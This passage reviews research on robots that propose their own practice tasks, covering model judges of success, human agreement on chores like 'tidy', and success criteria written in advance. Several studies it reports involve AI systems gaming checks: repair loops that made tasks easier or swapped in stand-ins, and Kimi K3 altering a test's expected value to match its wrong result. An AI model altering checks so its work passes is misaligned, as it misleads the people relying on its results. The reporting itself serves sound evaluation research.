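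Evidence from simulated robots is similar. Zhang and colleagues let their system invent its own practice tasks, then tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that grades attempts with predicates. The system averaged 43.8%, against 23.2% for a simpler system that hadn't practised. The labels were evidently good enough for practice to help, but no one checked them against the intended tasks.

### How unclear labels can distort the choice of tasks

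FIND also uses its labels to choose what the robot practises next. It keeps the last 20 labels for each task and calculates the success rate p. The task's weight is then

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where ε is a small positive number that stops any task from disappearing altogether. FIND picks at random among the feasible tasks, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A task that the robot passes 95% of the time has a weight of 0.05, as long as ε is no larger than that.

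Suppose one task is so unclear that its labels are like coin flips, perhaps because the judge keeps switching between conflicting interpretations of the task. Its success rate stays around 50% and its weight around 0.5. With only 20 labels, the rate will fluctuate, mostly between 28% and 72%, but it won't settle at a high value because the robot's skill no longer affects the label.

The effect on practice can be large. Suppose that all eight tasks in a library are feasible and the robot passes seven of them 95% of the time. The share of practice that goes to the eighth depends on its labels:

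| Labels for the eighth task | Weight | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% successes, like the others | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 59% |
| Always failure | 1 | 74% |
| Always success | ε | 12.5% or less |

In the second row, the robot spends most of its time on the task it can learn least from. In the third, the judge may interpret the task so strictly that the robot never passes, even if it already does the task as intended. In the last row, a lenient judge passes every attempt, so the robot hardly practises a task it may be unable to do.

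This follows from the published rule, but there is no evidence that it happened in FIND, whose tasks were clearly worded and whose judge made no mistakes in the test. Fang and colleagues observe that the robot keeps practicing tasks with low or fluctuating success rates, as they intended. When the labels are accurate, a fluctuating rate means the policy is unreliable, which practice can fix.

Zhang and colleagues' rule is even more vulnerable to coin-flip labels. These push the part of the score that depends on success, 4r(1 − r), towards its maximum of 1, while a success rate of 95% gives only 0.19. The unclear task would gradually lose its advantage as its novelty score fell. However, r is measured for each skill rather than each task, so the labels of an unclear task that requires grasping may also change the scores of clear tasks that require it. Their system also hides skills that repeatedly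 fail, so an overly strict judge could make it abandon working code.

SOAR's rule counts only attempts, so it avoids all of this. The eighth task in the example would get about the same share as the others whatever its labels were. But the robot also practises a task it has mastered as often as one it keeps failing. Fang and colleagues found that improvement was much slower without their weighting, so builders have a good reason to use the labels.

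A proposer could also favour tasks on which the robot is improving, an option the SIMA Team mention for theirs. Coin-flip labels show no improvement on average, but the success rate would typically change by about 16 percentage points by chance between one set of 20 labels and the next. A system would need longer histories to tell such changes apart from learning.

### Why these records don't isolate wording

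| System | Who chose the tasks | Who graded the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, human operators | A model, freely | Probably people |
| Ahn and colleagues, RT-2 and scripted program | A model, from fixed forms | Probably people |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model, from researchers' lists | A model, from the final image |
| Fang and colleagues | A weighted rule, from researchers' list | A model, from images before and after |
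| Wang and colleagues | A model, limited by demonstrations | A model, through a yes-or-no question |
| Yin and colleagues | A model, freely | Nobody |
| The SIMA Team, open-ended practice | A model, freely | A model, from video of a game |
| Zhang and colleagues | A model, freely | A model, in simulation |

Only the last two systems combine free proposals with automatic labels, and neither practised on real robots. Among the systems that did, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to this combination. The reasons builders give for avoiding it are mostly about what the robot can do, though they may have avoided it because they expected trouble with grading.

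None of the studies isolates the effect of wording. The systems differ in their robots, policies, judges and tasks, so the difference between AutoRT's 4.7% for RT-2 and FIND's 71.9% can't be attributed to clearer instructions. The comparisons within each study vary other things, such as the training method or the rule for choosing tasks.

A direct test would have the judge grade many recorded attempts under both a vague and a precise instruction, as in the white-mug example. People would grade the same attempts by the meaning the proposer had written down in advance. Any difference between the judge's two error rates would come from the wording, apart from random variation between runs. The test wouldn't require a robot, because Zhou and colleagues have published more than 30,000 attempts, including failures, with their instructions and labels. Their tasks are so plain, though, that somebody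 would first have to write vaguer versions.

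## Whether people and models agree on when a task is done

People who share a written rule for success usually agree on whether a robot succeeded. They agree less on what the rule should be, for example where a salt shaker belongs in a tidy kitchen. Tests of models as judges mostly use attempts whose outcome is not in dispute, so the scores mainly measure how well the models see what happened, and much less how they interpret vague instructions.

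### How non-experts define a chore

In *BEHAVIOR*, Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) present a simulated benchmark of 100 household activities drawn from a US government survey of how people spend their time. To have ordinary people rather than researchers define the activities, they hired freelancers, who needed no background in logic or programming. Each freelancer saw the name of an activity, chose the relevant rooms and objects, and built a starting state and a goal out of blocks on a screen. Software turned the blocks into predicates such as "inside" and "on top of", joined by words like "and", "not" and "for all". The freelancers could press a button to check whether the simulator could set up the scene and whether the goal was feasible.

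A program can grade attempts against the resulting goals, but the goals reflect many decisions that the activity's name leaves open. One published definition of packing lunches requires a hamburger, an apple and water to be in a basket, and the basket to be on the countertop. A definition of serving hors d'oeuvres requires all the sausages to be on one tray and all the cherries on another, so a mixed tray would fail even though many hosts would happily serve one. The researchers had also made some decisions before the freelancers started, such as changing "packing lunches" to "packing four lunches".

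Srivastava and colleagues include two alternative definitions of every activity to reflect the different ways people understand and carry out the same chore. They offer the pairs as variety and don't use them to measure disagreement. Each definition has its own objects and starting scene, so a goal about hamburgers can't be used to grade attempts in a kitchen stocked with sandwiches. To measure disagreement, someone would have to rewrite both goals for the same kitchen, run a set of attempts and count how often the verdicts differ. That count would give the mismatch d from the earlier calculation, with one person's reading in place of the judge's.

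The larger successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has only one definition for each of its 1,000 activities, so it can't show whether people would define the same activity in the same way. Five experienced annotators checked a subset of each type of annotation and approved more than 96.8%. Approval is an easier test of agreement than independently writing the same answer, because a reviewer who would have defined "tidy the counter" as a bare counter might still accept "everything in neat order".

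### Where people think things belong

The reading of "tidy" that puts each thing in its usual place depends on people knowing, or agreeing on, what that place is. *Housekeep* (2022) describes a study that asked people where in a given room an object belongs in a tidy house, and where it tends to lie in an untidy one. The researchers collected ten answers for every pairing of 268 objects with 17 rooms. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

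κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, roughly 0.2 to 0.6 on the usual scale, even after the researchers had kept only the eight answers in ten that agreed most with one another.

*Housekeep* treats the majority's preferences as the correct answers, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but a particular household may side with the minority. *Break Out the Silverware* (2025) gets closer to the facts of individual homes by using pictures from 74 people's kitchens and asking those people where they kept things such as bottle openers and painkillers. When several annotators had labelled an item and no two agreed, the researchers picked one of the labels at random, so in the finished dataset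 that label looks as definite as one everybody chose.

Some objects probably have a much more settled place than others. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026), 200 people said in which rooms they would expect to find 15 everyday objects, and rated how fixed each object's place was from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Builders could use such ratings to decide which "put it away" tasks need information about the household before a robot starts.

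### How well raters of robot attempts agree

Agreement is much higher when people apply a rule someone else has already written. For *PROVE* (2026), one annotator used a fixed rubric to grade whether simulated attempts physically completed the task. A second annotator graded 1,000 of the same attempts and agreed on 95.4% of them. The paper's automatic judge matched the first annotator on 96.83% of the full benchmark. When agreement is this high, a benchmark is of little use for comparing judges, because the remaining errors may be in the labels.

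Even with a rubric, some labels are harder to apply than others. In *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take computers apart, two raters labelled the same attempts in three sets of 100 cases. They agreed on all 100 cases for "success", 98 for "wrong location" and 93 for "near". "Near" may have been the hardest because it has no obvious boundary, though the gap between 93 and 98 could be chance.

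Scores for the quality of an attempt can look more consistent than they are. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 robot videos with an agreement of 0.951, where 1 is perfect, but that figure is for the average of all eight raters. The standard conversion gives a reliability of only about 0.71 for one rater, and a robot system with a human judge will usually have just one. *Eval-Actions* (2026) reports that individual experts ranked attempts much as the other nine experts did, with a correlation of 0.91. But the experts were told whether each attempt had succeeded before they scored it, and completion was one of the things they scored.

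Agreement can also be tested by having people carry out instructions and checking the results. For *ReRef-3D* (2026), three people placed objects in 3D scenes according to 100 written instructions. All three placements met the benchmark's criteria on 93 instructions, all three failed on 3, and the results were split on 4. The same person differed from the other two in all four splits. Two of the three shared failures and three of the four splits involved putting something in the corner of a table, probably because people and the benchmark drew the boundary of "corner" differently. Nobody had trouble with instructions that used "nearest", "farthest" or "between".

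Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. The person who dissented in the split judgments agreed with each of the others on 96% of instructions, but they all judged almost every placement valid, so chance would produce about 90% agreement. Kappa is therefore only (0.96 − 0.904) / (1 − 0.904), or 0.58.

### Successful attempts that people rated as poor

People and a program applied different standards to the same robot attempts in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three robot policies in a simulator on four kinds of task. They collected 908 attempts that the simulator's checker had passed, after excluding others in which, for example, the object had started in its target position. Two engineers watched the videos and rated each attempt as high, medium or low quality. They agreed closely (κ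 = 0.85), and a third person settled their disagreements.

| Task | What the checker required | Passed | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Object lifted at least 2 cm for five frames | 384 | 117 (30%) |
| Move near | Object within 5 cm of the other | 233 | 108 (46%) |
| Put in | Object entirely inside the other | 123 | 22 (18%) |
| Put on | Object balanced on top of the other | 168 | 60 (36%) |

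The engineers rated 307 of the 908 attempts, about a third, as low quality. Many of the faults were in how the robot moved, such as dropping the object several times before lifting it. Someone could call that clumsy and still accept that the robot had picked the object up, so this doesn't mean that a third of the success labels were wrong.

The "move near" task is more relevant to unclear wording. The engineers marked attempts down if the object ended up facing a different way, because an open bottle might spill. The checker measured only distance. Both are defensible interpretations of "move the bottle near the can", but they differ on what the final scene should look like. The researchers had already written the orientation rule into the rubric, so the engineers' agreement shows that they could apply the rule, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

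The standard also changed how the policies compared. On "pick up", the checker passed 161 attempts by the policy π₀ and 191 by SpatialVLA. Counting only high-quality attempts widened the gap, with 51 for π₀ and 132 for SpatialVLA. On "put in", π₀ led 72 to 42 under the checker but only 25 to 24 on high-quality attempts. A system trained on every pass would learn from many attempts that these engineers wouldn't want a robot to copy.

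### Whether models recover the goals people wrote

*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) tests how well 18 language models can turn an instruction into the formal goal that a person attached to it, using two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. It scores each model by *precision*, the share of the model's conditions that appear in the annotated goal, and *recall*, the share of the annotated conditions that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are.

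OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall F1 in VirtualHome, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest in BEHAVIOR. Other models led on particular kinds of condition. For example, on conditions about the states of objects, Gemini 1.5 Pro was best in BEHAVIOR and Cohere's Command R was best in VirtualHome. All of these models are now about two years old, so the rankings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

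The F1 score is also an awkward measure of agreement about success, because it doesn't reflect how often a missing condition changes the verdict. Suppose an annotated goal has ten conditions and the model writes nine of them correctly, with no extras. Its F1 is 0.95. If the missing condition is that the cupboard door is closed, the model's goal passes attempts that meet the other nine conditions but leave the door open. The same omission does no harm if the robot always closes the door.

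Treating one annotated goal as correct is also a problem because BEHAVIOR has two definitions of each activity, and a model that perfectly reproduced one could lose marks against the other. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) first fine-tuned a model on the benchmark's output conventions, then trained it to choose between complete candidate goals. In the benchmark's household scenes, this method beat plain prompting, step-by-step reasoning and approaches based on knowledge graphs. Some of that gain could come from learning how these annotators write goals, which is less useful if the robot has to satisfy other people.

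### How well models judge attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test of models as judges. It gives 13 models the instruction and the images or video from each of 2,197 attempts. The attempts come from 14 public sources, 12 of which use real robots. The main score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of actual successes that the judge passes and the share of actual failures that it rejects. A judge that passes every attempt gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 0.50 however many successes the dataset contains.

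SOAR's judge passed every real success and, going by the published figures, rejected about 67% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.84, compared with a plain accuracy of 0.79. A judge that rejected every failure and a third of the successes would have the same balanced accuracy but would be far better for selecting training data.

The best model in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and most of the evidence suggests that its main difficulty was visual perception. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On one set of assembly tasks, where a part might stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60 in the main comparison. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini mark the region of the image that would decide the outcome, then judge a crop of that region. This raised its score from 0.773 to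 0.797 with no change to the instruction.

Newer models are probably much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several judges on 268 attempts from ArmnetBench, which is also one of FailBench's sources. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% balanced accuracy with only four frames per attempt. On FailBench's ArmnetBench sample, the best score was 0.78 in the main comparison and 0.83 in later runs with everything outside the marked region blacked out. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of attempts. Chen's own judge, which was trained on other ArmnetBench recordings, reached 95.2% on ArmnetBench but only 78.2% on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

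We can learn little about unclear wording from these scores, because the researchers removed many of the unclear cases. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out the middle categories that some sources used, such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress". Chen had one person label 200 videos from public datasets. That person found 65 ambiguous, so the reported accuracy of 93.3% covers only the other 135. These exclusions are sensible for counting clear mistakes, but a robot that sets its own tasks will also produce unclear attempts like the ones removed.

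FailBench may still mix different definitions of success. One source, BotFails, labels anomalies frame by frame, and Navasardyan and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if any frame has one, even if the robot might have recovered by the end. Another source rates attempts from 1 to 5, and the benchmark counts only a 5 as success. A judge given only the instruction and the recording has no access to these rules. Eleven of the 13 judges got the same 59 attempts wrong. Reviewing those attempts could show how many had outcomes that were hard to see and how many depended on an unstated rule.

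### The lean towards "success"

Navasardyan and colleagues report that models tend to judge an attempt successful when the evidence is ambiguous. They base this mainly on the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. In one case, a toy was lying at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but the model marked the attempt as successful without settling this. In another case, it marked a failed attempt to stack objects as successful after finding no particular reason to think that the attempt had failed.

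The researchers attribute such cases to poor camera angles or vague success criteria. Either could explain the toy case, since the camera may not have shown where the toy was, or the criterion may not have made clear whether its position counted as "in". They examined only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and say their observations have no statistical support.

The scores offer some evidence that the strongest judges tend to mistake failures for successes. Of the 30 staged failures in one source, Gemini caught only 12 in the main comparison and 17 in a later run. But two judges trained specifically to detect failures called nearly everything a failure, including most of the real successes. So builders can't assume that an unfamiliar judge will be lenient, and should measure how often it accepts failures and how often it rejects successes on their own robot's attempts.

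If the lean does extend to unclear wording, it matters a lot for self-proposed tasks. A judge that resolves every doubt in favour of success would combine the most generous parts of several interpretations. For "tidy the counter", it might pass a row of mugs because the counter is neat, and a full drawer because the counter is bare. The robot would then have two easy ways to pass, and training on the passes would encourage both.

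### Changing the criterion while the recording stays the same

*RoboLineage* (2026) comes close to the direct test of wording described earlier, in which a judge grades the same recordings under a vague and a precise instruction. It describes a system that reviews robot attempts and selects which to use as training data. Before the review, each task gets a "contract" that includes success criteria, written from the task's goal and the robot's available sensors. Two experts independently labelled 500 attempts, and their labels served as the correct answers.

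The researchers then replayed 100 attempts with altered contracts. Rewording the goal had little effect in pilot runs. Underspecified or wrong success criteria made the system's reviews worse and caused it to send more attempts for further review. This is consistent with the system relying much more on the written criteria than on the exact wording of the goal.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to write better criteria, but it doesn't quite address the problem with self-proposed tasks. It groups criteria that describe the wrong outcome with underspecified ones, which leave the judge to fill in what's missing. It also doesn't show whether the judge fills in the same thing each time. Running the judge several times with the same underspecified criterion would test this.

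### Asking what the user meant

A robot with a user can ask what an ambiguous instruction means. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes AmbResVLM, a system that does this. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to classify the instruction as ambiguous or not, and generates a question if it is. It then uses the answer to identify the right object for the robot's policy. In trials on a real robot, average success was 97.1%, compared with 69.6% for a similar system that couldn't ask questions.

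Chisari and colleagues ran three tasks, such as placing a cup on a tray, under four conditions, with 20 attempts at each combination. Averaging their results over the three tasks shows where the improvement came from:

| Objects in the scene | Couldn't ask | Could ask |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Others of the same colour | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Several of the same kind; user wants the one from training | 76.7% | 95.0% |
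| Several of the same kind; user wants another one | 10.0% | 96.7% |

Almost four fifths of the gain came from the last condition, where, for example, the policy had learned with a blue cup and the user now wanted a yellow one. The system that couldn't ask had no way to find this out and usually went for the blue cup. The trials therefore show that AmbResVLM can act on the user's answer and, unsurprisingly, that telling a robot which object to use helps.

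There is much less evidence that AmbResVLM can detect when a task is ambiguous and it should ask a question. Chisari and colleagues tested this separately on a dataset with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear tasks. If the test portion had the same balance, a robot that asked about every task would have an F1 score of 0.67. AmbResVLM scored 0.68 in simulation and 0.59 on real images. It flagged 78% of the ambiguous tasks in the real images and, under the same assumption, roughly 85% of the clear ones. The researchers acknowledge that it asks too often. In the robot trials, a system that always asked might have done just as well.

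AmbResVLM deals with only one of the four kinds of unclear wording, where the instruction fits several objects. The user already knows which cup they meant, but might have to look at a few coiled cords before deciding how neat the coiling should be.

### Who can answer when no user set the task

When a language model invents a task for a robot, nobody has asked for it, so there may be no intention to discover. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) train a simulated robot to ask questions without a human user. The robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, and a language model answers its questions with yes or no. The language model can answer because the researchers' simulator has already chosen the target cup and the model has access to that choice.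 The method therefore doesn't show how to find an intention when nobody has supplied one.

The proposer could fill the same role if it had to provide an interpretation along with the task. When a system prompts it to define "tidy", it may well generate a definition only then. That does no harm before the attempt, provided that the system stores the definition and gives it to the judge. After the attempt, the proposer could generate whichever definition fits the result. For example, if the robot had lined up the mugs, the proposer could define "tidy" as neatly arranged.

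A person responsible for the robot would be a better authority on what a particular household or office wants. AutoRT already had a person supervising several robots at once, so answering occasional questions seems feasible, but it wouldn't be if the robot also asked about 85% of the clear tasks. Reusing answers would reduce the work. The owner could say once that letters stay at the far end of the counter, and the system could apply this to every later task involving letters.

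Builders of a policy for many homes could survey likely users and adopt the most common interpretation of the task. The findings on where objects belong suggest this would suit some tasks better than others. Even a clear majority preference would be wrong for many households, so the stored instruction should include the chosen interpretation instead of just the word "tidy". SIMA 2's team used people's preferences between attempts to adjust its judge's rubric, but somebody still has to decide how good an attempt must be to count as a success.

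For some tasks, it may not be worth deciding whether the robot succeeded. The system can store the recording without a success label, much as Chen left the 65 ambiguous videos unscored. It loses a training example for the policy but can still use the recording to train a world model, as in PlayWorld. The judge must be able to return "unclear" as well as success and failure, and it needs a rule for when to do so. Without that rule, a judge that leans towards success will seldom return "unclear".

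## Writing the success condition when the task is proposed

A proposer can settle what a task means by writing the success criterion before the robot moves. The judge then applies that criterion instead of working out what a word like "tidy" means after seeing the result. Builders of simulated robots and software agents have tried several versions of this, mostly with good results. But a precise criterion can still be wrong or fail to match the instruction stored with it, and on a real robot it is often hard to test.

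### What the proposer has to write down

A *task schema* is a fixed set of fields that every proposed task must include. The fields described here come from several systems, each of which uses only some of them.

The instruction is the sentence that the policy receives and the system stores with the recording. It should describe the outcome as fully as ordinary language allows, because the policy learns to connect these words with whatever the criterion rewards. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the instruction for one simulated task, to open the drawer at least 10 cm, includes the exact success condition. The instruction for another, to turn on the hot water, omits the requirement that the tap turn by at least 0.314 radians, or 18 degrees.

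The success condition lists objects by name instead of using phrases such as "all the food items". *GRS* (Zook, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a photo of a table into a simulated task. One task it proposes is to pack the food into an open box, and the accompanying list includes mustard and mayonnaise, so condiments count as food. Each object also needs one fixed name, so that the instruction and the checker refer to the same object.

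The starting state in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) includes positions, whether anything holds an object in place, whether the robot is already gripping something and whether a connection is already loose. Without the starting state, a judge can't tell whether the robot opened a drawer or the drawer was already open.

The end state is a set of predicates joined by "and". Some tasks also need conditions on what happens along the way. In one *LLM4Robot-Bench* task, the robot must lift a piece of jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point. "Pick up the glass and put it back down" needs a similar condition.

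A success condition can define words like "near" with a numerical tolerance. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) counts an object as "next to" its destination if it is within 10 cm, twice the distance that the checker in Valle and colleagues' study allowed for "move near". Either number may be reasonable, and writing it down at least keeps it the same for every attempt.

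The form should also say how long the end state must hold, since a cup on the edge of a shelf can satisfy the criterion for a moment and then fall. *SEES* (2026) confirms success only after three consecutive positive states, and *Mulligan* (2026) requires an inserted marker to stay fully seated after the robot lets go. The form should include a time limit as well. *Mulligan* allows roughly three times the length of a typical successful attempt, which gives the robot 57 seconds to route a cable.

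Another field lists the evidence that the judge will see. Chen's judge receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last image from each extra camera. This is probably enough to follow a slow task, but a brief collision could fall between two frames. A proposer that has this list can avoid writing conditions that the judge can't check from the images.

The last two fields give example outcomes that should pass and others that should fail, which the builders use to test the criterion. If the checker returns success for an example that should fail, the builders have found an error without running the robot.

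### Four tests before the robot starts

A completed form can still describe a bad task, so the system should test it before the robot makes an attempt.

The success criterion must be false when the task starts. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026), which sets out formal conditions for successful manipulation, describes a check that returns false if the goal state already holds, because the robot can't cause something that is already true. This test should apply to the criterion as a whole. Individual conditions within it, such as "the letters are at the far end of the counter", may be true from the start and are included to make sure the robot doesn't undo them.

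The criterion must also be reachable, and the best proof is an example of reaching it. In a simulator, a scripted controller can often produce one with little effort. On a real robot, a demonstration takes about as much effort as an attempt, so builders usually rely on a model's estimate of what is feasible, as in SOAR and FIND.

Each condition must be observable, so the form should name an image or sensor that can show whether it was met. "The mugs are in the cupboard" can't be checked if the door will be shut and there is no camera inside. The builders could add a camera, have the robot open the door at the end, or change the condition.

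Finally, the criterion should match how a second model interprets the task from only the instruction and the starting scene. To check this, the system can have the second model grade a set of possible final scenes and compare its grades with the criterion's results. This works better than comparing text, because two criteria can be worded differently and still be equivalent.

Scenes that separate the likely readings, such as a bare counter with everything in a drawer, are more useful than random ones. If the two readings disagree on 20% of likely outcomes, ten random scenes will miss the disagreement about 11% of the time, and if they disagree on 5%, about 60% of the time. Even with well-chosen scenes, agreement is only modest evidence, since models often share mistakes. Disagreement is more informative because it often means that the instruction leaves something out.

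### "Tidy the counter", rewritten

Here is one way to complete the form for the counter with two mugs, a box of cereal and some letters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Put both mugs and the cereal in the open cupboard, and leave the letters at the far end of the counter |
| Objects | Mug 1, mug 2, cereal box, every letter in the starting image, cupboard, counter |
| Starting state | Mugs and cereal on the counter; letters at the far end; cupboard door open |
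| End state | Mugs and cereal inside the cupboard; every letter at the far end of the counter; gripper empty |
| Tolerances | "Inside" means entirely behind the cupboard's front edge; "far end" means the last 40 cm |
| Time | True in two images taken five seconds apart after the arm has moved away; limit of five minutes |
| Evidence | Images of the counter and the inside of the cupboard, before and after |
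| Should pass | Mugs and cereal in the cupboard, with the letters in a loose heap or a square stack |
| Should fail | Nothing moved; everything in the drawer; everything in a neat row on the counter; one white mug left against the white tiles |

This criterion matches the Home reading's verdicts on all four final scenes compared earlier. The judge can still miss the white mug, but it can no longer count one upright mug as tidy enough.

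Several of these entries are arbitrary. The proposer could equally have required a bare counter or a neat one, or defined the far end as the last 30 cm. A mug lying on its side in the cupboard passes, and so does a counter covered in crumbs. The door stays open to keep the result visible to the camera, although most people would want it closed. But whether the mugs belong in the cupboard is a fact about the household, which the proposer may have guessed wrong and the owner can correct.

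The system should store this long instruction with the recording instead of "tidy the counter". The drawback is that the policy learns to put mugs away without learning what "tidy" means. When the owner later asks for a tidy counter, another model will have to turn the request into a specific instruction.

### Criteria for simulated robots

In an early system of this kind, described in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, Ha, Florence and Song (2023) used GPT-3 to write success checks for tasks that people had chosen. GPT-3 divided each task into subtasks and wrote a short piece of code to check each one. The code could read contacts and joint positions from the simulator. For "raise the mailbox flag", it checked whether the flag's hinge was up. After a failure, the robot tried again from wherever the objects had ended up, with a new randomly chosen grasp. The system then trained a policy on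 the attempts that had passed.

Checking and retrying raised the data-collecting robot's average success rate from 8.8% to 33.8% across five groups of tasks. A policy trained on the resulting data reached 67.0%, compared with 32.2% for one trained on data collected without retries. People, rather than GPT-3, wrote the checks used for these final scores. But part of the gain comes from having more tries, and Ha and colleagues didn't compare checks written in advance with a judge that interprets the instruction after the attempt, so the results don't isolate the benefit of writing the criterion first.

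A written check can include a requirement that the task description leaves out. One of their tasks, "Send the package for return", doesn't mention the mailbox flag, but the robot has to raise it so that somebody collects the package. Once the code includes the flag, every attempt has to meet that requirement. This depends on the model writing the right code, which GPT-3 did 91.1% of the time and two versions of Llama 2 did only 48.3% and 10.0% of the time. These models are old, and current ones are probably much better.

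Zook and colleagues' system can repair its own tests. A vision-language model writes the simulation for a proposed task, and a language model writes tests to check whether a scripted controller can complete the task. If a test fails, a component called the router selects whether to change the simulation or the test. The system can make up to ten repairs. With the router, the controller received an average of 0.71 of the available reward. It received 0.65 when the system could repair only the simulation, and 0.49 when it couldn't repair anything.

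Some of this improvement came from making the tasks easier. Repairs removed objects, enlarged target areas or gave the controller more steps. Sometimes the model replaced key parts of the simulation with stand-ins, which bypassed the intended behaviour. The tests could also be weak. One test shown in the paper passes once the controller issues a single pick-and-place command, whether or not any object moved.

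A system that repairs its own criteria therefore needs to repeat all four tests after each change. Suppose a repair drops the mustard from the list for the packing task. If the mustard is still on the table, the robot can leave it there and pass, even though the instruction says to pack all the food. The instruction and the list still match only if the mustard is also gone from the table.

### What software agents show about each field

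The best evidence on what each field contributes comes from software, where a program can inspect the final state exactly. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained agents on jobs such as customer service for an online shop. The proposer, Llama 3.1 8B, explores the available tools, then writes an instruction, a checker, an example solution and three failure cases. The system runs the code and keeps a proposal only if the solution passes the checker and every failure case fails it.

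The researchers added these requirements one at a time, and one of them inspected 50 attempts for each version:

| Requirement | Proposals kept | Main fault in the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The checker runs | 47.7% | Ambiguous or impossible tasks |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Fewer impossible tasks, but more false successes |
| All failure cases also fail | 5.2% | No false successes, but some incomplete instructions |

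Requiring a valid solution increased false successes because a checker that accepts anything also accepts the example solution. Suppose 10 of 100 checkers accept everything and the other 90 are sound, but the proposer's example solution is correct only a tenth of the time. The requirement keeps all 10 bad checkers but only the 9 sound ones whose example solution is correct, so the share of bad checkers rises from 10% to 53%. Requiring checkers to reject failure cases as well removes the bad ones, since they accept everything. Finding no false successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

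The fault that remained, a checker requiring something the instruction doesn't specify, is the most important one for loosely worded robot tasks. One instruction asked the agent to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. If the checker accepts only a particular order, the agent can follow the instruction and still fail. The example solution and failure cases don't catch this because the proposer wrote them for that order. A second model given only the instruction might choose another order and expose the problem.

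Training on these tasks raised the agent's average success on existing benchmarks from 12.0% to 23.5%, compared with 12.9% for an earlier method called PAE. PAE is the closest software equivalent of a robot loop without defined success conditions, because its proposer writes only an instruction and the same model judges the result. But PAE's proposer also doesn't explore the tools first, which could explain part of the difference.

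In another experiment, a stronger model demonstrated the tasks, and the agent learned from every demonstration, whether or not it succeeded. The gap between the two methods then shrank to 2.1 percentage points (32.2% against 30.1%). This suggests that much of the earlier gap came from better labels, although better tasks may also matter more when a weak model has to solve them by itself.

A success criterion can run without errors and still be wrong. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent build working copies of 149 websites. For each task, a language model wrote a program that queried the site's database. One task asked for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and the program searched the database for the answer that the checker would require.

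People who reviewed a sample of about 30 tasks found that 90% were possible to carry out, but only 76% of the checkers graded them correctly. The most common cause of wrong grades was that resetting a site changed its randomly generated contents while the checker kept the old answer. A robot task's checker could fail in the same way if somebody put the letters back in a different place and it still used their old position. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the programs reliably detected and fixed these errors.

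Despite the faulty checkers, training on these tasks raised one small model's success on unfamiliar websites from 7.9% to 13.9%. In separate tests on copies of particular sites, agents trained this way improved more than agents trained with PAE. Chae and colleagues attribute this partly to PAE's ambiguous tasks, some of which have several plausible answers. PAE's judge can pass an agent that lands on the wrong page if the page looks relevant.

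A proposer can also show that a task is reachable by doing it. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer acts in a software or text-based environment and finishes its own task, and the system saves the resulting changes as the success criterion. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, this raised success to 45.8%, from 29.5% with a proposer that wrote tasks without acting. The version without acting also used a less reliable criterion, the most common result among several attempts, so the improvement isn't due to reachability alone.

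A saved result contains details that the task doesn't require. Liu and colleagues therefore added rules about which differences to ignore, so that in a text-based household any apple counts. For a real counter, builders would need to set a tolerance for how far a mug may be from where the proposer left it.

### One shared criterion or two independent ones

If the judge uses the proposer's criterion, the mismatch d between their readings is zero. But a mistake in the criterion then affects every label and can't be detected from the labels.

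This has happened in scientific software. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined programs that models had written to calculate how materials deform, together with the models' own tests. In 71 of the failed cases (28.5%), the program and its reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material in both, so their results agreed. In another, it replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong result.

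*SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory procedures into tasks for a simulated robot. The system first converts each procedure into a list of steps and objects. One agent then writes the robot's program, and another writes the success conditions from the same list without seeing the program, so it can't adjust the conditions to fit what the program does. The system runs the program and accepts the task only if the success conditions are met and a separate visual reviewer finds that the images match the original procedure.

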